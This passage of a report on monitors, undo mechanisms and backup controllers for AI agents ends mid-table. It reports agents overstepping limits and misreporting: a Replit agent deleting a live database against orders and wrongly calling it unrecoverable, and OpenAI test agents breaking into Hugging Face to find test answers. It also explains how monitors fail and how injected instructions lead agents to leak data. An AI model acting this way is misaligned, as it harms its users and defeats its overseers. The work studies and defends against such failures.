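| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Remove a colleague's access |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Never act without explicit authorisation | Email the customers |

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes and call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call an email to outsiders irreversible even if the agent can delete the stored message, because the content has reached them. Each label is reasonable for some emails. A correction mostly fixes a wrong meeting time, but no follow-up can undo the disclosure of customers' home addresses in an attachment. The class therefore depends on what the agent sends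 as well as on the tool it uses, and a monitor that checks only the tool's name will misclassify one of these two emails.

Zhai and colleagues conclude from their classes that better planning cannot remove the loss from an action the agent has already taken. Their proof follows almost directly from the definitions. If an action counts as compensable only when offsetting it involves some loss, no algorithm can offset it without loss. The useful implication is that designers can reduce the loss by giving agents different tools or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

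Planning still affects how much good work the agent throws away. When a user changes the instructions partway through a task, Zhai and colleagues have the agent go back only as far as the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

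### How many tools have no undo?

Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. They classed 333 tools (62.1%) as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 (21.5%) as irreversible. Of the 203 tools that have an effect, 56.7% are irreversible and only 15% allow exact restoration.

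The two authors drafted those labels with AI assistance, and their own check gives little reason to trust any single label. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. An AI system proposed 139 of those ratings, which Sufi approved in a batch. Even with a coauthor reviewing the labels with AI help, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry. Another 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry labels restorable, but the review rated only two tools restorable.

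Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this is neither independent agreement nor a measure of accuracy. Many of the differences come from questions that the scale leaves open, such as whether a change counts as seen by outsiders if it triggers an automatic notification. The review also contained mistakes, such as rating a browser tool as harmless although it can write to a file. Still, most of the differences are in the same direction, and if the review is closer to the truth, exact restoration is rarer than the registry suggests.

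The percentages also describe the available tools, not how often an agent calls each one. This is a problem for Zhai and colleagues, who derive a minimum number of costly actions from the share of a task's tools that are hard to undo. Their bound requires the agent to use its tools about equally often. Suppose an agent has one tool for reading files and another for sending email, and only the email tool is irreversible. If it reads 50 files and sends one email, only one of its 51 calls is irreversible, though half its tools are.

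### When a correct restoration destroys someone's work

Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether named undo procedures do what people expect. In one experiment, an agent saved a copy of a text file, then edited the original. In some versions, a colleague then edited the original too, either in a different paragraph or on the same line. The researchers tried three ways to undo the agent's edit, each on four variants of the file.

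Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text but also erased the colleague's work. A more cautious procedure restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the file unchanged. The third procedure, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to work out who changed what. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person.

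Let s be the original file, a the agent's change and b the colleague's later change. The file is now b(a(s)). Restoring a snapshot returns it to s, but the shop wants b(s), the colleague's work without the agent's mistake. A program can find b(s) if the colleague's change makes sense without the agent's. But b(s) may not exist if the colleague rewrote a sentence that the agent had added.

Undoing an agent's action in a database also destroyed a colleague's work. The agent created a table, the colleague added a row to it, and the undo deleted both. The database then matched its original state, so a check against that state would have reported success. In Git, which developers use to track versions of code, the usual command for undoing the last commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. A safer procedure for database updates reversed a change only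 if the row still held the value the agent had written. It worked when the colleague had edited a different row, and did nothing when the colleague had edited the same one.

The same action can be undone in one program but not in another. After an agent closed a browser tab with unfinished text in a plain text box, reopening the tab recovered the text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a formatted editor was lost in all three browsers.

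These staged cases, with small files and edits made one after another, show that exact restoration can itself cause harm, but not how often undo procedures fail in practice. A backup controller that restores a whole system from last night's copy would erase a day of everybody's work, and the monitor would have to count that loss when assessing whether the recovery policy is safe.

### Asking before the irreversible step

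An action that can't be undone can only be stopped beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how much human attention this would take by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo, a test suite that plants malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. They included 1,209 normal runs and 47 in which an attack had succeeded. In 29 of those 47, the researchers could tell which action had carried out the attack, and they checked which rules would have paused it for approval.

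| Rule for asking a person | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approvals requested in the normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ask by reversibility class, with a guard on outgoing data | 29 | 1,904 |

Once the agent has read something, the guard treats any call that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. That includes opening a web page, because a hijacked agent can put stolen data into the address it requests. All 11 additional attack actions depend on treating web visits this way. When the researchers treated them as ordinary reading, the figure fell back to 18. The replay therefore supports watching for leaks through tools that look read-only, but gives little evidence for the five classes themselves.

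The rule also didn't reduce interruptions, although Waghmare and Sufi had hoped it would. It asked for approval about 1.6 times per normal run, and only 119 of the 770 successful normal runs would have finished without a request. Saving copies of private files, so that the agent could edit them without asking, removed just one of the 1,904 requests. A replay also can't show whether a person would have refused to approve the attack. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless actions may well approve that one too.

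In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), software decides whether an action is reversible enough to allow. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change, using rules that a person has written for each tool. It gives each step a score φ. A true inverse scores w, the rule-writer's confidence in it, and a compensation scores w × (1 − loss). Irreversible steps and effects on outsiders score 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the action if this is below 0.80.

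In the furniture shop example, with invented weights, restoring the file might score 0.95, and a refund that loses 5% might score 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. POLAR would let the agent edit the file and pay the printer, but it would refuse the email, which would score 0 even if the prices were correct. The gate does not restore anything itself, and Kang and colleagues describe the reverse sequence as a hypothesis that might fail when tried.

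POLAR raised average reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of six models and three sets of customer-service tasks. On airline tasks, reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. Kang and colleagues built a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation scheme for comparison, and it showed the same split. On retail tasks, POLAR cut gpt-oss-120B's reward from 0.455 to 0.213. Reward may fall because a good agent's irreversible actions are often the ones the customer asked for, though the study doesn't establish this. Task reward is also a poor measure of how much harm the refusals prevented.

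### What current rollback systems can restore

Systems that undo actions are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 435 works, calls rollback "the rarest capability" of agents with lasting memory. *UndoBench* (2026) was designed to fill a related gap in testing by measuring an agent's ability to complete a task separately from its ability to recover when a fault interrupts the task halfway.

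One of the most complete examples repairs cloud services. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, give one agent the job of fixing a fault and another the job of undoing failed fixes, which makes the second a kind of recovery policy. The system scores the severity of a fault as

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines.

The repair agent may run up to 20 commands. If the severity μ has not risen afterwards, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them one by one, starting with the last. In one example, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and undoing the change brings it back to 15.

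STRATUS can undo its repair agent's actions because it controls which commands the agent can use. It refuses commands that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also lets only one agent make changes at a time, so undoing a change doesn't interfere with someone else's later work, as long as no human is changing the same system. On two test suites, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents.

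Chen and colleagues prove that, if every undo is exact, the visible severity never rises above its starting level. "Visible" here means visible to the other agents between repairs. A customer who tries to use the service while the severity is at 30 still sees the failure, and the undo doesn't restore the lost minutes. The severity score μ also counts only technical faults, so a repair that cleared every alert by opening a private database to the internet would lower μ, and STRATUS would keep it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo remains difficult where a system interacts with the outside world.

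For longer programming tasks, *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's working memory and the files in its workspace before each decision. An agent that gets stuck can restore both to an earlier point and take along a short note about what went wrong. In one task, an agent repaired a software library, then ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. It rewound to just before that command, kept the repairs, and ran the tool correctly.

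With GPT-5.4, rewinding raised the share of completed tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. In another test, the agent continued from each of 50 failed attempts. It recovered 30% of them when it could rewind and 8% when it could not.

The agent's memory and its files have to be rolled back together. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the memory but left the files changed, success fell to 43.9%, below the 62.2% of agents that never rewound. Such an agent works from a memory of an earlier stage of the task, which no longer matches the files. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in existing tools, some of which save the chat history but miss changes to the computer. The note about the failed attempt matters too, since success was only 51.2% without it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) refines this idea by keeping lessons from the abandoned attempt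 and dropping its claims about the current state, which the rollback has made false. This method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives tested.

AgentRewind restores only the workspace. It does not undo network requests or calls to outside services, although it avoids triggering them again when it rewinds. At the furniture shop, it could fully restore the price list, but it could not recover the £3,000 paid to the printer or recall the email sent to customers. The large gains come from tasks in which nearly everything that mattered was a file, so they provide little evidence about agents that mainly deal with people.

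### Harms with no inverse

Some effects lie beyond all of these methods because they exist in other people's minds, computers and plans.

*Disclosure* is the clearest case of an action that cannot be undone. Deleting a message removes one copy of the information, but everyone who read it still knows what it said. A recovery policy can at most make the information less useful. This works well for a leaked password, because the owner can change it, provided the backup acts before an intruder does. It does not work for a customer's medical history, which nobody can change.

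*Copied code* is similarly hard to recall. An agent that publishes a faulty or malicious program can withdraw its own copy, but it may not know which other machines have copies. Even if it did, it could only ask the owners to delete them.

Full compensation does not necessarily restore *lost trust*. A customer who gets a full refund after a wrong charge may still take their business elsewhere. More messages from the same agent may not help, particularly if the mistake was itself a message.

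*Reliance* is the easiest harm to overlook, because the people affected may have done nothing unusual. A customer sees the table at £45, orders ten for a café, and cancels an order with another shop. In the notation for the shared file, the customer's decision is a change b that made sense only because of the agent's change a. Removing a therefore leaves the customer worse off than if the email had never arrived. Even an exchange that cancels a mistaken trade cannot undo what the traders did because of it.

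If the failure set includes such a harm, the point of no return is the moment the action takes effect. Once the email is sent, no policy can undo the harm, so a monitor has to decide before the agent sends it. A backup that takes over afterwards can only limit the harm, for example by warning the customers, stopping further orders and telling the owner who has already bought something. The shop could then honour the wrong price for people who relied on it, at a cost of £405 a table.

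## Can a recovery policy be built without a reliable model of how the world responds?

To stop a harmful email before an agent sends it, a monitor has to predict what the email will lead to. A monitor for a braking car can use the formula for stopping distance, but few other systems have such a formula. Engineers can compute the safe states of some small systems exactly, and they can train a neural network to estimate them for larger ones. Some researchers now use a language model to predict what a software agent's action will do.

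### Why exact safe sets exist only for small systems

To compute the safety value function exactly, a computer divides the possible states into a grid, stores a value for each cell, and applies the recursion to every cell until the values stop changing.

The car heading for the queue needs only two numbers, its distance and its speed. With 100 grid points for each, the table has 10,000 cells. Every further number multiplies the table's size by 100. A drone with three position and three velocity coordinates needs 100⁶ = 10¹² cells, which fill four terabytes at four bytes each. Two such drones need 10²⁴ cells, and a computer that updates a billion cells a second would take more than 30 million years to update each cell once.

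Software agents are even less suited to this method. Their state is mostly text, and a language model turns even a short paragraph into hundreds of thousands of numbers. The computer also has to estimate values between grid points, which relies on neighbouring points behaving alike. But prices of £45 and £450 differ by only one character and have very different consequences for the shop.

### Learned safe sets for robots

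A neural network can estimate the value of a state without storing a table. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use this approach for robots that see through cameras. Their "latent safety filter" takes three steps to build:

1. A world model learns from recordings of the robot. One part compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and another predicts how an action will change that list.
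2. A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states are failures. Its output serves as the margin.
3. A learning algorithm tries out actions inside the world model, without moving the robot, and learns both the safety value and a recovery policy.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. Two coordinates and a heading describe the car, so they could compute the exact answer on a grid for comparison. The latent state had 544 numbers, far too many for a grid. Even so, the learned monitor wrongly classified a state as safe in only 0.3% of cases and as unsafe in 2.1%. The learned recovery policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting points where the exact controller can avoid it, compared with 246 for a policy trained on the car's true position.

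They also tried the filter on a real robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. A spill would be very hard to predict with an equation but is easy to see in a picture. A badly trained controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet.

These results depend on what the recordings cover. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the car's training data, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. That error was cautious, but data that left out a dangerous manoeuvre could lead the filter to treat unsafe states as safe. For the arm, the team recorded 1,300 attempts, including 150 in which they spilled the sweets on purpose, but developers can't deliberately leak real customer databases to teach a monitor what comes before a leak.

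### ReGuard, a learned backup for language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theory to language-model agents. It is probably the most direct test so far of a backup architecture for such agents. Its system, ReGuard, is a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B) trained further for safety.

An ordinary language model scores each possible next word by how well it continues the text. ReGuard instead scores each possible action by estimating how close the system will come to failure if it takes that action and then acts as safely as it can. One network therefore serves as both the monitor and the recovery policy. If the agent proposes an action with a positive score, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard takes over and chooses the action with the highest score. ReGuard doesn't need access to the agent's internal workings, so designers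 can use the same ReGuard with different agents.

The scores come from trial and error in a simulator. After each action, the simulator reports the new margin, and training moves the score towards

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }.

Here z is the agent's text-based representation of the situation and a is the action. The action leads to a new state of the world s′, with margin ℓ(s′), and a new representation z′. The discount factor γ is 0.99. With γ = 1, the value of an action is the smaller of the next margin and the best value available afterwards, which is the rule from control theory.

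The discount is there because the undiscounted equation can have many solutions. For example, a parked car that stays 10 m from the nearest obstacle forever should have a value of 10, but with γ = 1 the equation reduces to Q = min{10, Q}, which every number up to 10 satisfies. An algorithm that started with a guess of −50 would never correct it. With γ = 0.99, the equation becomes Q = 0.1 + 0.99 × min{10, Q}, whose only solution is 10.

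Discounting can make a doomed state look safe because it gives extra weight to the near future. Suppose the margin will stay at 10 for n more steps and then drop to −1 for good, whatever the agent does. Failure is unavoidable, so the state's value should be −1. The discounted equation instead gives 10 − 11γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive once n reaches 10, so even an exact solution would classify the state as safe. Raising γ to 0.999 prevents the error until n reaches 96, but it slows learning. Software failures often follow this pattern, with nothing visibly wrong until a deadline passes. In the driving tests below, Pandya and colleagues used a version of the equation that also requires the car to reach a goal, which rules out this particular error.

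Training a language model purely for safety can also turn its output into gibberish. The usual remedy penalises the model for drifting from its original scores, but that would shift the zero threshold that separates safe from unsafe actions. ReGuard instead chooses only among words that were plausible under the original model.

### Driving from a text description

In the first test, a simulated car travels along a track at 10 m/s and cannot stop. Every half second, the model reads a description of the car's position, the track's edges and two obstacles, and chooses to steer left, right or straight on. A run succeeds if the car reaches the end without hitting anything or leaving the track. Here each recovery policy drove the whole way by itself:

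| System | Runs that succeeded | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained on that filter's answers | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Using only text, ReGuard came within eight percentage points of a filter that reads the car's exact position. The comparison with GPT-5 shows how much training on outcomes can improve a very small model, but it is weaker evidence of what a newer model could do with time to reason.

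ReGuard was worse at monitoring than at driving. Pandya and colleagues checked whether its recovery policy could still have saved the car after each proposed action. The monitor correctly accepted 99% of the actions the policy could recover from, but flagged only 56% of those it could not. It let the rest through because it overestimated the policy's ability to recover.

The same monitor agreed almost perfectly with the true-state filter about whether any safe action was left, with an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets. ReGuard had learned roughly the safe set, where a very good driver could stay safe. A backup architecture needs to identify the smaller fallback-safe set, where its own recovery policy succeeds. Training encourages confusion between the two sets because the equation values each state by the best next action, even if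 the network will later fail to pick it.

GPT-5 made the opposite mistake. It flagged 92% of the unrecoverable actions but classified only 2% of the recoverable ones as safe, so as a monitor it would have taken control from the agent almost all the time.

### A monitor that looks one step ahead

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a backup, with Llama models of three sizes as the task policy. ReGuard produced more successful runs than any other guardrail they tried. One of the others was based on LlamaGuard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They retrained it to predict whether the next steering action would cause a crash, and had it refuse any action that it predicted would.

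The LlamaGuard version had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused. A real car would still be moving after a refusal. The LlamaGuard version completed no more runs than the unguarded agents did.

Next, they gave this monitor a good recovery policy, which had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone. The success rate still barely improved, for geometric reasons. The car moves 5 m between decisions, and its tightest turn has a radius of 12 m. Suppose it is heading for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 10 m. To miss the obstacle, the car's turning circle must stay clear of it, so the centres of the two circles must be at least 22 m apart. By Pythagoras, the car must start turning at least √(22² − 12²) ≈ 18.4 m from the obstacle's centre, or 8.4 m from its edge.

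A monitor that looks one step ahead lets the car drive straight as long as the next 5 m are clear. At 7 m from the edge, the car passes this check although no steering can save it. The car needs 5 m for the next step and 8.4 m for the turn after it, so the monitor should block driving straight at any distance below 13.4 m. A better recovery policy cannot make up for a handover that comes too late, so the monitor must account for how much room the policy needs.

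### Shopping carts and stubborn drivers

The shopping test used a simulated web shop. The agent started with up to ten items in its cart and could remove at most five before checkout, and the total had to end up below $50. ReGuard succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts, compared with 5 of 8 for the same model before training. GPT-4o also succeeded with 7, without any training for the task.

Eight carts are too few to say much about ReGuard. The task is also easier than it sounds, because a short program that removes the five most expensive items would succeed whenever success is possible. GPT-4o's result suggests that a large model may already have good recovery policies for familiar situations. That would help designers, but they would still need to find out where those policies fail.

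In the third test, ReGuard advised a driver played by a larger Llama model. One version of the driver followed advice only if it sounded very urgent, and otherwise did the opposite. This driver reached the goal in 42.9% of runs with advice from the untrained model and 53.3% with advice from ReGuard. When ReGuard gave advice only if its monitor detected danger, the success rate was 41.6%, compared with 26.4% without advice.

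These figures are low considering how much help ReGuard had. Its instructions contained the correct steering action and explained that the driver responded only to urgency. The experiment therefore measured whether ReGuard could persuade the driver to take that action, and more than half of the runs with occasional advice still failed. A recovery policy that works through other people can fail even when the correct action is known.

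### How far these results reach

ReGuard shows that a recovery policy can run without an explicit world model. During training, however, a simulator served as that model. It computed the result of each action over hundreds of thousands of training steps, and the car could crash without hurting anyone. Pandya and colleagues list the need for a simulator with reliable outcomes as a limitation, and say that many kinds of agents still lack one.

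For the two policies in the driving table that learned from verdicts on single actions, success depended heavily on the source of those verdicts. The policy trained on the true-state filter's verdicts succeeded in 81.9% of runs, compared with 44.4% for the policy trained on a language model's verdicts. In business or negotiation, a language model's opinion may be the only training signal available.

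In every test, closeness to failure was also a known number, either the distance to an obstacle or edge or the money left in the budget. A designer can subtract a cart total from $50, but has no similar formula for how close an email is to a breach of trust. The requirement was fixed as well, which Pandya and colleagues name as a second limitation. They leave building a guardrail that adapts to different people's needs for future work.

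The paper claims no formal guarantee for ReGuard. It notes that statistical tests after training could bound ReGuard's error rate, but only for situations like those tested. The two obstacles on the track never moved, so the experiments don't show how well ReGuard would drive on a different track.

### Can a language model replace the simulator?

Language models contain a lot of information about websites and software, so they are an obvious candidate for the missing simulator. *SafePred* (2026) proposes a guardrail for computer-using agents in which a language model predicts the immediate and delayed risks of an action before the agent takes it. In one example, an agent deletes old log files that an auditor later needs. A monitor that examined only the next screen would miss this risk because the deletion looks harmless at first.

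For such a guardrail to work, the predictions have to be accurate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested this in text-based environments by giving models the history of a task and the next action and asking for the exact response. They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on recordings from each environment. These are some of the results:

| Model | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Online shopping (WebShop) |
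|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 99.9% | 79.1% |

Exact matching is a strict test, since a response can differ in ways that don't matter for safety. But the gap between the two environments probably reflects how varied their responses are. The household tasks follow a small set of rules, which the trained model learned almost completely. A shop can return many different search results, and the model still got one response in five wrong after training on 70,000 recorded sessions.

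*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that training also raised accuracy from 18.9% to 73.8% on the conversational benchmark τ²-bench, where the model's predictions include what a customer will say. Real errors are not independent, but if they were, a model with 73.8% accuracy would predict five steps in a row correctly only 22% of the time. An agent can look at the actual state after each step and start again from there, but a monitor that has to decide before the first step cannot.

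Li and colleagues tested the trained world model over whole tasks by having agents work inside it, then repeating the same actions in the actual environment. In the household tasks, the repeated actions succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 62% when agents worked directly in the actual environment. In the shop, success fell from 30% when working directly to 20% with repeated actions. Most of the drift came from search results that the world model invented. When the simulation began with real results, GPT-4o's actions transferred almost perfectly.

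The world model was also less reliable for weaker agents, whose odd choices led to situations unlike those in the recordings it had learned from. This is a problem for a monitor because it is needed most when the task policy does something unusual. Training on recordings from several different agents reduced the problem in another environment.

Predicting whole procedures appears to be harder than predicting single steps. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed three models a web or desktop screen, an action and two possible next screens. The models picked the right one in 77% to 86% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. When the models had to write out a full procedure, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched how the software worked.

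When the models were given the relevant passage from a tutorial, the judge found that 85% to 95% of their plans matched the reference procedures. Those procedures came from the tutorials, so the models had in effect seen the answers. If an agent does something nobody has documented, there is no such passage to provide. The three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

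*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, likewise concludes that accuracy on single steps does not guarantee reliability over many. It describes an earlier test in which language models had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that the environment makes on its own. A backup controller needs to predict these environmental changes when deciding whether to stop.

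### Do the predictions make agents safer?

A world model can be useful even if it isn't accurate enough to support a guarantee. In the online shop, checkout ends the task and the agent cannot undo it. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and buy only if the world model predicted success. With up to four such checks, all seven agents tested succeeded more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 61% to 65%, and GPT-5's from 51% to 53.8%.

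When allowed up to 50 checks, Claude dropped back to 62% and GPT-5 to 51.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the conversation history and push the agent into behaviour that the world model predicts less well. Even at its best, Claude failed about a third of the tasks. The check is therefore a reasonable way to avoid some bad purchases, but it is far less reliable than the monitor in the safety-filter theorem, which must never be wrong.

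*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tests the idea more directly. It compares agents that get no predictions, agents that get predictions as advice, and agents whose actions a guardrail restricts based on the predictions. It finds the predictions unreliable for the risks that matter most to safety, especially over longer horizons. It also examines whether agents base their decisions on the predictions, since a correct warning doesn't help if the agent ignores it.

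None of these studies covers financial markets, where prediction should be even harder. If an agent sells a large holding, the price it gets depends on how other traders respond, and those traders may be trying to predict what the agent will do.

Bajcsy and Fisac are more hopeful about the long run, arguing that safety filters built from AI models will give stronger assurances as the models improve. The gains from training support this argument where recordings are plentiful and the rules stay the same. But better models alone won't supply records of rare disasters, and they can't remove uncertainty about what other people will decide to do.

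### People who respond to the agent

People's responses are harder to predict than those of physical obstacles such as walls, which don't move when a car steers towards them. A customer who receives an apology may accept it, demand compensation or post it online, depending on beliefs and intentions that the agent can't see. If a person could reply in ten relevantly different ways at each turn, a six-turn conversation could go a million different ways.

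Past data may not show how people would respond to a recovery policy, because their responses depend on what the agent does. Records of customers talking to the task policy show how they respond to ordinary service, but provide little evidence of how they would respond if a recovery policy suddenly cancelled their orders. A good backup also rarely intervenes, so it collects little data of its own. ReGuard avoided these problems because its simulated driver followed the same instructions in every run.

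Control engineers often deal with such uncertainty by planning for the worst behaviour within some bound. Bajcsy and Fisac note that for two aircraft that might collide, the bound can come from physical limits, such as each plane's maximum thrust. This approach needs no estimate of how likely each behaviour is, and it covers unusual people whom a model of the average user would overlook. But when an AI agent deals with a customer, physics sets hardly any limits on what that customer can write or decide.

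Let H be the set of human actions that the designers allow for. Adding an action to H can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it, because a single policy has to avoid failure whichever actions in H people take.

Suppose the furniture shop has £5,000 in the bank and has taken £20,000 in advance payments, which customers can reclaim if they cancel. The failure set is an overdrawn account, and no new income is due this month:

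| Largest share of advance payments that customers might reclaim | Most the shop would have to refund | What the agent can safely spend |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £2,000 | £3,000 |
| 25% | £5,000 | Nothing |
| 100% | £20,000 | Nothing, and the shop is already outside the safe set |

Under the last assumption, the shop would have to keep every advance payment unspent until delivery. That is possible, but many small businesses use this money to buy materials.

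Other assumptions leave no safe state. Suppose the failure set includes any customer losing money to fraud, and H includes customers giving their passwords to strangers. The fraud could then happen even while the agent is switched off, so no policy can rule it out and the safe set is empty. Bajcsy and Fisac don't discuss this case, but it follows from their definition. The safety-filter theorem never applies here, because it requires a safe starting point. A monitor that followed these assumptions would reject every action and leave the recovery policy permanently in control, even though that policy couldn't prevent the fraud either.

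Designers therefore have to exclude some behaviour that could happen. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest excluding reckless acts by people who understand the consequences. This would remove some of the password cases, but not the case of a customer deceived by a fraudster. They also suggest asking a language model to generate a range of plausible human responses and basing the bounds on those.

Simulated conversations are good for showing how people usually respond, but a safety bound must also cover rare responses. If a message provokes a dangerous response in one conversation out of 1,000, a set of 100 simulated conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, even if the simulation is perfectly realistic. That response would occur about 1,000 times in a million real conversations, and a guarantee based on samples that missed it would cover none of those cases.

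## How late can a backup take over from a software agent?

A monitor that cannot predict a harm may still notice it as it begins. Whether that is early enough depends on three delays. The monitor takes a time D to detect the danger, the switch takes a time S to stop the agent and put the recovery policy in charge, and the recovery policy takes a time R to prevent the harm. If the harm would otherwise happen at a time T after the first sign of danger, the backup works only if

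D + S + R < T.

The fastest available recovery must start by T − R, so detection and switching must finish by then.

Suppose an agent at the furniture shop pastes the password for the shop's payment system into a public web page at 10:00, and a thief would use it at 10:40. Changing the password takes ten minutes, so the point of no return is 10:30. If a scanner finds the page after 15 minutes and an engineer takes another ten to respond, the new password is in place by 10:35 and the thief gets nothing. If the engineer is in a meeting until 10:35, the shop loses money. In practice the engineer would not know the deadline, because nobody can measure how long a thief will take to find a password the way a car can measure its distance to the queue.

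### When a single call is enough

The car in the first section can allow for a delay by handing over earlier, because at a constant 20 m/s its safety value V falls by only 20 m every second. Engineers can do the same for any system in which V has a maximum rate of fall L, by leaving a buffer of L × (D + S).

Software agents have no such maximum rate. When an agent emails the shop's customer list to 5,000 people, the addresses go from private to public at once, with no intermediate state that could warn a monitor. Once the action takes effect, T is zero, so a backup with any delay takes over too late.

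A recovery switch cannot help in such a case. Only a gate can, meaning a check that blocks or delays the action before it takes effect. The monitor in Simplex is already a gate, because it examines each command before passing it on. But after it stops a car from accelerating, the car is still moving and the backup has to brake, whereas after it stops the email, the backup has nothing left to do. A better recovery policy would therefore not help, because the outcome depends entirely on whether the monitor judges that one call correctly.

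The monitor also gets only one chance to catch a single irreversible call. Suppose it overlooks a danger 10% of the time. If it could check five times before the point of no return, as it might with a car, and its errors were independent, it would miss the danger every time in only one case out of 100,000. Real errors are rarely independent, so the car's advantage is smaller than this. Repeated checks also don't help if none of them looks far enough ahead, as with the one-step monitor in the ReGuard experiments.

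A call can also look irreversible when it can be undone. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no more changes. It then told him that he could not roll back the deletion, but he tried anyway and the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

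No backup controller could have stepped in between the agent's command and the loss of the data. Lemkin got his data back because a recoverable copy already existed, and the speed of the response mattered little. The agent also wrongly judged recovery impossible, so a recovery policy that relied on the task policy's assessment would have given up too early. Masad's remedy is a gate that keeps the agent out of the live database, so the agent cannot delete it.

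### Harm in small steps

Some harms build up over many actions, none of which looks dangerous. Suppose the shop has £5,000 in the bank and lets its agent make any payment below £500 without approval. If the agent makes twelve payments of £450, the twelfth overdraws the account, though it looks exactly like the first. A monitor can easily prevent this by keeping a running total.

Timing a takeover is harder when the steps don't add up in a common unit. For example, one agent makes a folder public so that the printer can download pictures for the catalogue. A week later, a second agent tidies the shop's files and moves the customer list into that folder. A monitor that judges each call separately would allow both, and so would one that tracks only a single agent's actions. To stop the second agent in time, a monitor would have to detect that someone had made the folder public and that it was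 still public.

### Harm that appears late

A long delay between cause and harm should help a backup by making T larger, but it usually makes D larger too, because nobody has a reason to look while nothing is visibly wrong. By the time somebody does look, the agent may have finished its task, and stopping it would then achieve nothing.

An agent can do immediate harm that goes unnoticed, as when it reads confidential data and leaves no obvious trace. It can also leave behind something that does damage only later, such as a faulty program that runs at the end of the month. If somebody finds the program before it runs, there is still time to prevent the harm. Once the agent has read the confidential data, a faster response can only limit what happens next.

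The repair can also grow before anyone detects the fault. If an agent publishes a faulty software package, somebody has to find and inspect every machine that has run it. Each new download adds to R, so an hour's delay in detection can add far more than an hour of repair.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident involves all of these difficulties. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the solutions to the test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds.

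OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. Together with Hugging Face's own account, it gives this sequence of detection and response:

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring tools detected | Response |
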